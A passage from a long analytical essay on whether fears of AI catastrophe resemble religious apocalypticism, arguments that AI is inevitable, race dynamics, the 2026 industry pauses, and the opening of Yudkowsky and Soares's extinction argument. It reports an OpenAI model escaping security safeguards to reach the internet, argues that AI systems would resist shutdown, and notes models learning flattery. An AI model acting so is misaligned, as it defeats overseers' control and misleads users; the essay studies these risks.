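The singularity fits the end-times pattern only in part. Moravec warns that humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" may be eaten by more advanced beings. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits), compares this to damnation for late adopters in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He has a point about the plot, but Moravec's losers suffer for being slow rather than wicked, so a wicked person who uploaded early would do fine.

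Extinction forecasts fit the end-times pattern much worse, because they include no new world and no new bodies. They also have no judgment like the one in Revelation, where God separates the righteous from the wicked. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues together with Nate Soares that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, wrote in 2023 that the dead would include children who "did not do anything wrong".

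In his later work, Geraci also calls something an apocalypse only if a new age follows it. In ThePrint's excerpt from his book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, he therefore objects to calling Hollywood disaster films apocalyptic. Hughes finds that religions hardly ever predict an end without redemption. Even in the Norse Ragnarök, where gods and humans are defeated and the earth is destroyed, a new earth appears and a few survivors live on it in peace.

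The remaining similarities between secular warnings about AI and end-times belief are a sudden end, a call to act before it is too late, and a small group who say they saw it coming. A warning from astronomers who had found a large asteroid heading for Earth would have these features too. The parallel is closer when a writer adds that a well-designed superintelligence would cure every disease and make people immortal, because AI is then both the possible destroyer and the possible saviour.

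### What the believer is supposed to do

Hughes sorts end-times beliefs by the role they give people. Christian premillennialists expect the world to become terrible until Christ returns to put it right. They are generally fatalistic about these events and think believers can at most save souls before the end. Amillennialists think the promised age is already under way, for example through the work of the Church. Postmillennialists think people must first achieve certain things, such as establishing Christian rule.

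He finds the same three attitudes in communism. Some Marxists thought capitalism would bring about the revolution through its own workings. Some communists abroad believed Stalin or Mao had already built paradise. Leninists thought a revolutionary party had to lead the workers to it. He says most believers in the singularity treat technological progress as independent of human action. Kurzweil points out that his trends continued through wars, plagues and depressions, while his critics answer that he leaves out technologies that stalled.

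Besides fatalism, Hughes identifies three other errors: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism and the messianic belief that one leader, group or project has a unique role in securing the future. Utopians set the probability of catastrophe, P(C given a), too low, and apocalyptic thinkers set it too high. Messianic thinkers treat it as depending almost entirely on what their own side does. Staff at an AI company who believed that only their company could build superintelligence safely would risk making the messianic error.

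### Finding prophets and prayers

Two studies from 2026 look for religious patterns in what people say about AI. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) use "GPTheology" to mean treating ChatGPT and similar systems as semi-divine oracles. They searched six Reddit forums, ranging from r/singularity to r/Christianity, for phrases about AI as a god, AI as a saviour, AI prophecies, and prayer or ritual. For each theme, they took the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant forums, with up to ten comments on each, which gave 2,051 texts in total.

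A small language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted 7,857 religious or spiritual statements from these texts. An algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar statements, and the model summarized each merged pair. This produced 29 trees, each with a general theme at its root and the original statements at its tips. Some users called the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds" or hoped to survive death as uploaded minds. Others consulted ChatGPT much as people once consulted oracles.

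The study shows that such talk exists and what forms it takes, but not how common it is, because the search phrases included "worship AI" and "pray to AI". Cheres and colleagues searched for religious language, so finding it doesn't confirm, as they say it does, that users' religious framing arose organically. Some users were also joking, including one who said he stayed polite to the AI so that it would spare him when the revolution came.

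In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) examine how famous people talk about AI, among them OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They searched for material that combined AI with words like "apocalypse" and "doomsday", starting with figures who were prominent in the press in 2023 and following leads to books, interviews and posts. They read this material as biblical scholars read scripture. They conclude that, mostly without knowing it, these "AI prophets" use habits of speech that go back to the Hebrew prophets.

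Their best example is Harari's warning that AI might extinguish the light of consciousness and leave the universe in darkness, which they compare to Jeremiah's vision of a ruined earth under heavens that had no light. Other matches are weaker. They connect Altman's phrase "we'll see in the coming years" to two Hebrew words for a prophet that come from verbs of seeing. When Harari denies that he is a prophet, they reply that Amos denied it too. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as signs of prophecy, neither is much evidence of it, and the preachers who match AI to Revelation have the same problem.

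Lagerkvist and colleagues explain that a Hebrew prophet's presence was a reason for hope even when he predicted disaster, because it meant that people might still avert or survive the disaster. On this reading, someone can sound like a prophet of doom while believing, unlike a fatalist, that warning people can still help.

### Ideology and interest

Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres focus more on ideology than on scripture. Their 2024 article *The TESCREAL Bundle* is named after the initials of seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements hope to transcend human limits through technology, to reason and do good more effectively, or to secure a very long future for humanity. Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle drives the race to build artificial general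 intelligence, a system that could do nearly any intellectual task. They trace the bundle's ideas to twentieth-century eugenics and see promises of utopia and fears of extinction as products of the same outlook.

The grouping captures real links between people and funders, but it covers people who want opposite things. Some want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and others want governments to ban it. A eugenicist ancestor also can't tell anyone whether an AI system will resist being switched off. Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on this history. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, because engineers can't properly test a system that is meant to do everything. (Syed Mustafa Ali makes a related complaint about Geraci in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, arguing that his account leaves out race.)

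A simpler suspicion is that people predict salvation or doom because it brings in money. Geraci reports that lobbying by Kurzweil and others led the US Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. Kurzweil's Singularity University opened at a NASA research park with funding from Google and used his books as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

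Warnings can also be profitable. In May 2023 Altman and other business leaders signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on building AI. Lagerkvist and colleagues say that such stories seem to attract investment. This is plausible, because a warning that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. But Lagerkvist and colleagues don't compare companies that issue warnings with those that don't, and investors had other reasons to invest in AI, such as its rapidly growing use.

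Critics can also win readers, speaking invitations and research grants by attacking AI doom, and a Swedish foundation funded the programme on apocalyptic ideas that produced part of Lagerkvist and colleagues' research. Nearly everyone in the debate gains something from their position, so knowing who gains does little to settle who is right. It is still a good reason to see the evidence for anyone's probability before accepting it.

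### From "it resembles religion" to "it is false"

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories, partly because they reminded him of the creation story in Genesis. That resemblance had no bearing on whether they were true. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and most physicists came to accept that something like Lemaître's theory was right.

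Neither Geraci nor Hughes makes this mistake. Geraci says the religious ideas in AI books matter whether or not the predictions are accurate. Hughes says his essay is not meant to judge the evidence for catastrophic risks, and distinguishes the fear of nuclear war, which has a real basis, from the fear of a prophesied supernatural event.

A belief's origins matter when nothing else supports it. If people would tell end-times stories about any powerful new technology, dangerous or not, the popularity of such stories about AI is no evidence that AI is dangerous. This removes one bad reason for believing so, but it does not weaken evidence from experiments on AI systems or arguments about how they work.

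The resemblance could still be weak evidence against a forecast. If 80% of false forecasts of doom follow an end-times pattern and 60% of true ones do, someone who gave a forecast a 20% chance of being true and then noticed the pattern should lower that to about 16%. The real gap between the two rates may be smaller, since a true forecast of extinction would also have to say that the world is going to end.

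### Every past prediction has failed

The base-rate argument is better because it doesn't depend on where a prediction came from. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened, or a kind of prediction has come true, in comparable past cases. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it hasn't happened. Geraci remarks in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books don't have much of a track record of producing apocalypses. A sensible person would therefore give the next such prediction a low probability and ask for strong evidence before raising it.

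Laplace's rule of succession is one way to turn a record into a number. After s successes in n trials, it estimates the chance of success in the next trial as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For 200 failed predictions and no successes, this gives 1/202, or about 0.5%.

Only survivors can compile this record, so anyone alive to check it will find that every prediction of human extinction has failed, whether the risk was high or low. Suppose people had made 20 independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that all 20 would fail is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. If each had only a 1% chance, it would be about 82%. Ignoring survivorship, a clean record would therefore favour the lower risk by a factor of nearly seven. Given that someone is alive to check, however, the probability of a clean record is 1 under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then also 1, which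 means the record favours neither.

Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Some treat our existence as evidence that extinction is rare, since people are more likely to exist if it is, and this can restore the factor of seven. The problem affects only predictions that would leave no witnesses. If the rapture had happened, the people left behind would have noticed, so the record counts fully against many religious prophecies.

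The other trouble is deciding which predictions belong in the record. An AI forecast might belong with religious prophecies, or with technical warnings that describe how the harm would come about. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* applies the base-rate argument to technical warnings, and lists a century of them, though it grants that each has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation. Sorted by what happened afterwards, they look less uniform:

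| Technical warning | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air war will wipe out European civilisation (1930s) | The war came, and civilisation survived | Failed |
| Overpopulation will cause mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s | Food became more abundant | Failed |
| Growth will exhaust resources and poison the planet (*The Limits to Growth*, 1972) | Resources are more abundant so far, but the book looked ahead about a century | Not yet due |
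| Full-scale nuclear war will end civilisation | No such war has taken place | Untested |
| Chlorofluorocarbons will destroy the ozone layer | Countries agreed to replace them | Averted |
| Old software will fail on 1 January 2000 | Engineers rewrote it, and little went wrong | Disputed |

Forecasts about nuclear war are the closest match to forecasts of AI extinction, because both predict what would follow an event that hasn't happened. Palladium argues that the models of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, have done badly in partial tests, such as the Gulf War oil fires of 1991. Climate scientists still disagree about how good the models are, and only a nuclear war would test the whole forecast. Similarly, a forecast of what a superintelligence would do can't be proven wrong before someone builds one.

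Scientists identified the cause of ozone depletion, and governments acted on it. Counting this as another false alarm would treat a successful warning as a mistaken one. The Y2K software problem is a less clear case. Hughes reports that organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and other preparations. Many analysts think this spending prevented serious failures, but how much of it was necessary remains controversial.

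The table has only two clear failures left, for which Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/4, or 25%. This isn't a reliable estimate of the risk from AI. It is so high because the rule is applied to very little data, whereas the figure of 0.5% assumed 200 cases that may have little in common with AI. The base-rate argument still shifts the burden of proof onto the forecaster, but it can't give a precise probability until people agree on which cases to count.

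A failed forecast can still be largely right about the danger. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, through air power more than any other force. Civilisation survived, but cities were bombed and the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, according to Palladium. If AI killed the same share of humanity, more than half a billion people would die, even though predictions of extinction would have been wrong.

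### What the resemblance is useful for

Some ideas about AI spread more widely than the evidence for them warrants, partly because they follow a familiar plot. Readers already know the story of a fallen world, a coming crisis and a new age, so a writer who uses it has less to explain. Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts and found that 30% had read at least one of the apocalyptic AI books. He recruited them partly through a robotics website, so the figure may not hold for enthusiasts in general, but it suggests that the books reached well beyond a small circle of believers.

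The resemblance also suggests which mistakes to check for. Hughes warns that believers tend to divide the world into friends and enemies of the coming age, and to treat people whose beliefs differ slightly from their own as worse than enemies. He also cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that people who predict digital immortality usually expect it within their own lifetimes. Readers can also ask an AI forecaster, as they could an interpreter of prophecy, what would count as a failed prediction.

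None of these checks is conclusive, because an extreme view is sometimes correct. Hughes considers the fear people felt during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 entirely warranted. He also accepts that fatalism would be right about a gamma-ray burst from colliding neutron stars, since humanity couldn't stop it. But advanced AI, unlike such a burst, has to be built by people, so a fatalist about AI needs an argument that people can't stop themselves from building it.

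## The argument that advanced AI cannot be stopped

People build AI, so in principle they could decide not to. The usual reply is that nobody can decide for everybody, and if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. The fullest version of this reply is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, such as a ban on a technology, but they say the water eventually reaches the valley floor.

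Barnett and his co-founders expect full automation to bring great abundance and medical cures that could extend billions of lives, and they conclude, "We should be glad." They reject the claim that it will be catastrophic, so a pessimist who borrows their argument that full automation will arrive still needs another argument that it will end in disaster.

### Five steps to full automation

The argument runs as follows:

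1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do so independently.
3. Societies with no contact between them have arrived at much the same technologies.
4. Attempts to hold back a technology fail if it gives its users a large, quick advantage that nothing else offers.
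5. AI that replaces human workers entirely would give such an advantage, so somebody will build it.

Three pairs of inventors support the second step. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the process that now supplies the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost identical telephones on 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues add a recent case, inferring from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

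The third step draws on the example of Mexico in 1519. The Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, but like the Spanish they had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues infer from these similarities that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

The last step in the argument is about competition between countries. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room, but the person still has to be there. A robot could clean the room alone, and a factory could make a thousand such robots. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of virtually every job, and that any country that refused such machines would quickly fall far behind.

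### What simultaneous discovery shows

The pairs of inventors are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had never been born, the world would have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. The pairs are much weaker evidence that a society can't hold an invention back, because nobody was trying to hold back aluminium, jet engines or telephones. The examples also come only from inventions that people did make, so a list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out anything that was feasible for centuries but that nobody built.

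*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, looks for such missing inventions. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago has a commercial interest in an alternative approach to AI, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models aligned to individual users. One of his examples is the wheel, which the Aztecs put on children's toys but didn't use for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push carts too, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs. He also notes that the ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD.

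Barnett and colleagues could reply that wheels and complex machines did spread eventually. Drago says this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because any missing technology can be called late. He is right about the loosest form of the theory. But Mexico also suggests that a narrower version might hold where societies compete. The Aztecs managed without carts until they had to deal with people who had carts, ships and guns. Technologies spread much faster between competing societies than between isolated ones, and today's AI companies compete.

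The two sides disagree about GPT-4 for a similar reason. Drago thinks AI arrived early because people made choices that weren't obviously profitable. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a nonprofit. He believes these choices brought general AI decades closer. That is hard to establish, because once computing power was cheap enough, another laboratory might have made the same advances a few years later, though even a few years is a long time in AI.

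Even if the date of a discovery were fixed, people would still decide what to deploy, when, and with what precautions, and those decisions can greatly change the risk. The Soviet Union and the United States both learned to run nuclear reactors, but the Soviet reactors at Chernobyl lacked the full containment building that was standard in the West.

### Technologies that people have held back

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent exceptions to the fourth step. American regulation nearly ended the building of nuclear power stations, but they say this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power could do the same job for nearly the same price. They call human cloning a "genuine counterexample" on its face, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

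People who argue that advanced AI cannot be stopped prefer to compare it with technologies that have no substitute. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

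The table adds two cases to theirs, silk and biological weapons.

| Technology | What restraint achieved | What helped or hindered it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Few new American reactors for decades | Other fuels did the same job |
| Human cloning | No confirmed birth of a cloned person | Slow benefits, strong moral objections |
| Silk | China kept the method from the West for centuries | One country held the secret |
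| Encryption | Almost nothing | Anyone could copy the software |
| Biological weapons | A treaty banned them in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a huge programme | No inspections |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | Inspections, alliances, high cost |

Nuclear weapons are the best comparison, because they give a large and immediate advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine have them today. Germany, Japan and Sweden could all have built them and didn't, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. So governments have limited the spread of even this technology, by treaty and by protecting allies who might otherwise have wanted their own. But if one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe, limiting the technology to nine countries wouldn't help much.

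The fourth step rests on a sensible rule that restraint gets harder as a technology's advantage gets larger, faster and more difficult to obtain in other ways. All three conditions make AI hard to restrain, but the step goes too far in concluding that restraint is impossible. Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues can dismiss any example of a restrained technology by deciding, after the fact, that its advantage wasn't decisive. To avoid this objection, they would have to measure the advantage first and then predict whether a ban would fail.

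Drago's favourite precedent is renewable energy. Wind and solar power couldn't compete with coal at first, so governments subsidised them until they could. He wants people to subsidise AI that assists workers in the same way, including personal models, narrow scientific tools and systems that small groups can run themselves. The precedent shows that public money can change which technology is competitive, but people still burn a great deal of coal, so it isn't evidence that anyone can stop a technology they dislike. He concedes that his alternative is extremely speculative.

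Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, disputes the claim that economic incentives are unavoidable. He agrees that new technologies develop where there is profit to be made, but argues that regulation partly determines what is profitable. A fully automated company is less attractive to investors if the law makes its owners pay for any harm its AI systems cause. However, this argument covers only what one government can do within its own borders, and the incentive to keep up with other countries would remain.

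### When delay is enough

Barnett and colleagues claim only that people cannot forgo a transformative technology. They concede that people may be able to delay it or regulate its use, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about catastrophe.

Suppose that making superintelligence safe will take between 0 and 20 years of work, with every length in this range equally likely. If superintelligence arrives in 5 years, there is a 75% chance that the work will be unfinished. If it arrives in 10 years, the chance is 50%. A determinist can accept both cases, because superintelligence arrives in each, but the risk is lower in the second. In the formula for catastrophic risk, P(arrival given a) stays at 1 while P(C given arrival and a) falls. Greenblatt's estimates also fall as the time for safety work grows.

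The reply *Water Above the Ocean* is by a self-described technodeterminist, who thinks the way a society produces things largely determines what the society is like. Its main example is the British Empire. Britain was too small to hold its colonies forever, so independence was coming whatever anyone did, but few people would say that how it happened didn't matter. Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

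Delay has disadvantages as well. If AI would cure diseases, people will die waiting for it, and *Water Above the Ocean* favours faster adoption of self-driving cars for the same kind of reason. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it well. A pause in which safety researchers have no new models to study, or in which a less careful competitor takes the lead, could leave the world no safer than before. Barnett and colleagues may be right that the benefits of speed outweigh the dangers, but they give this question only a couple of paragraphs, and the claim that advanced AI is inevitable doesn't settle it.

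Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this contradicts the claim of inevitability, since people who believe their cause is inevitable have no need to recruit. He says the same of Calvin, who preached to people whose fate God had supposedly settled. Calvinists answer that preaching is how God brings the chosen to faith. The charge of inconsistency isn't quite fair to Mechanize either, because a person can think that automation is certain and still want it sooner. But if engineers can hasten automation by joining the company, others can presumably delay it by refusing to.

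Drago also quotes an earlier guess by Matthew Barnett that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett thinks people could live on welfare, investments and charity. Whether they would depends on laws and on who holds power, so even in his account people would still have much to decide after advanced AI arrives.

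### Reading the future off the past

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that much of the certainty about AI comes from theories of history rather than from knowledge of AI. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists treat the transformation as certain, and weak ones treat it as likely.

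The strong view is older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how fast coal output was doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the modern version in 1993. He argued that advanced AI would arrive because technology keeps accelerating, machines eventually improve themselves, and people will do anything to build it before their rivals.

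Much of the later argument has been about whether technological growth will level off. Kurzweil thinks technology as a whole grows exponentially. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, thinks growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens as it nears a limit. Past data can fit both, because the early part of an S-curve looks very much like an exponential. Modis hasn't found a reliable forecasting method either. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

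Fisher and Severini argue that the pace of progress depends on the balance between innovations and bottlenecks, the problems that hold up further progress. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, progress accelerates towards a singularity. If bottlenecks outpace innovations, it stagnates, and if the two keep pace, it stays roughly steady. They cite economists who estimate that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, which suggests that bottlenecks are outpacing innovations. They also doubt that expert surveys settle the matter. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on polls in which about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters themselves, and people who think general AI is a meaningless idea probably didn't bother to reply.

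This is a good criticism of anyone who claims certainty. It is weaker against forecasts made today, because some of the sceptical evidence is now out of date. Fisher and Severini quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI trained on human behaviour won't do better than humans. In October 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed quantum circuits, some at least ten times better than published designs, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic was describing its own product, but a person can now expect powerful AI soon without any theory that begins with coal or the Big Bang. That expectation still assumes that companies will keep building it, which is the point in dispute.

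### "If we don't, others will"

Vinge's third cause, competition, is the one that most often persuades people that AI can't be stopped. Competition can push even people who would like to stop to keep going. Two countries, A and B, can each pause AI development or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, and at first only their order matters.

| | B pauses | B races |
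|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B pauses and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

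Now suppose that A and B sign an agreement to pause, and that inspectors have a probability d of catching a secret programme in time for the other side to start racing again. A country that cheats gets 1 if it is caught and 4 if it isn't, so on average it gets

d × 1 + (1 − d) × 4 = 4 − 3d

A country that keeps the agreement gets 3, as long as the other does too. Keeping it is better whenever d is greater than 1/3, so inspectors who catch cheats half the time would be enough. The race argument therefore holds for a country acting alone or relying on promises, but can fail for countries that can check on each other. A report that Fudan University summarises draws the same practical conclusion about companies. It says that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer, and proposes that several countries pause at the same time, if the pause can be verified.

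Fear of losing control also changes the result. If A thinks that winning the race alone would probably end with an AI system that nobody controls, racing against a pausing rival might be worth 2 to it instead of 4. If B agrees, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, even without inspectors, but will still race if it expects the other to race.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more detailed model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The model is based on the gap in capability between the two sides, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. Depending on these factors, both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up. In the last case, the way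 out is for the country behind to become more afraid of a catastrophe, which cutting off its supply of chips doesn't achieve.

The main difficulty with an agreement to stop advanced AI is verifying compliance. The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Later arms treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks just like one answering ordinary questions. Inspectors would need to go inside, which is much more intrusive than satellite monitoring and would require rivals to let outsiders near their most valuable secrets. This practical obstacle makes agreement difficult, but engineers and diplomats can work on it.

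### How the belief feeds the race

In the version of the game where both sides fear losing control, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing gives A an average payoff of 3p, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is better only if p is more than 1/2.

If officials in A read that nothing can stop AI, they may lower p to 20%, in which case they will race. Officials in B can see this and will race too. Afterwards everybody can say that the race was inevitable, even though nothing about the technology changed. Fisher and Severini reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

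Claims about how much the winner of the AI race would gain have a similar effect. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. According to The New Indian Express, the KU Leuven model leaves the least room for agreement when the winner's advantage is this large. Both men may sincerely believe what they say, but either way their statements give Chinese officials a stronger reason to race.

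A change in beliefs would not necessarily end the race. In the original table, where racing while the other side stops is worth 4, each side races whatever it expects the other to do. Beliefs matter most when the parties are already partly willing to stop, and in 2026 some of them said they were.

### The pauses and appeals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,000 employees signed it, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but left open when those tools should be used.

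Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He rejected both building too fast and not building at all, which he said would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan: independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

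Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Before that Saturday, a believer in the race argument would hardly have predicted this. But agreeing in public is easy, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and the president as obstacles to slowing down.

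Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips that China can buy. Alberto concluded that the slowdown wasn't going to happen.

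Some companies slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively. The company also said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to Huamani and Chan.

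On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is about half of it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required at each successive level.

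Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a sceptical software engineer, questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause took place, since only the company knew the original date and only the company will decide when to resume. The engineer accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October in the papers for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so its customers would have noticed no pause. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, which looks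 like a more lasting sacrifice than the delay itself.

These pauses refute the cruder claim that competition leaves companies no freedom to slow down, but not the argument of Barnett and colleagues, who expected delays and would consider these minor. A six-week pause is about as likely whether or not a ten-year pause is possible, so it is weak evidence either way. The pauses also didn't test whether rivals would hold back once one of them had stopped, because no agreement obliged them to.

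Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build the next one. If evaluators inside the companies checked compliance, such a law would test the race argument far better than one company's pause. It would not bind Chinese developers, and Trump would probably have to sign it.

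## The argument that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone

Slowing the race only postpones superintelligence unless people use the extra time to make it safe or agree not to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody is close to making it safe. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found. MIRI's February 2025 essay *The Problem* makes much the same case.

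The argument has five premises. Companies grow AI systems without understanding them. Training doesn't determine which goals a system ends up with. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A system much more capable than people would win the resulting conflict with them. People would not get a second attempt.

### How a system could end up with the wrong goals

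Programmers write most software line by line, so they can usually find the line that causes a fault. To make a language model, they instead set up a network with billions of numbers, give it text and tasks, and let an algorithm change the numbers little by little to improve the network's scores. Nobody chooses the individual numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the system will do in a new situation.

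Few people dispute this premise. Amodei also compares training to growing something, though he reports some progress in understanding the resulting models. Anthropic's researchers can now identify tens of millions of "features" inside Claude that correspond to human ideas, and can change its behaviour by activating them.

The premise about goals is much more controversial. Yudkowsky and Soares sum it up in a chapter title, "You Don't Get What You Train For" (see MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 4*). Their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured one thing, passing on genes, but people ended up wanting other things instead, such as sugar and fat, which were good signs of nourishing food when food was scarce. Once people invented junk food, those tastes began to make them ill.

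MIRI expects something similar from AI. Developers can reward only the behaviour they see, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. The differences would show later, when the system had options it lacked in training. Small examples already exist. A common training method rewards answers that people rate highly, and models learn to flatter because people like flattery.

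Researchers divide the problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue, and inner alignment means getting the system to adopt that goal. Stories about wishes that go wrong are about outer alignment. MIRI thinks developers are far from facing that problem because they can't yet get a system to adopt a goal they choose.

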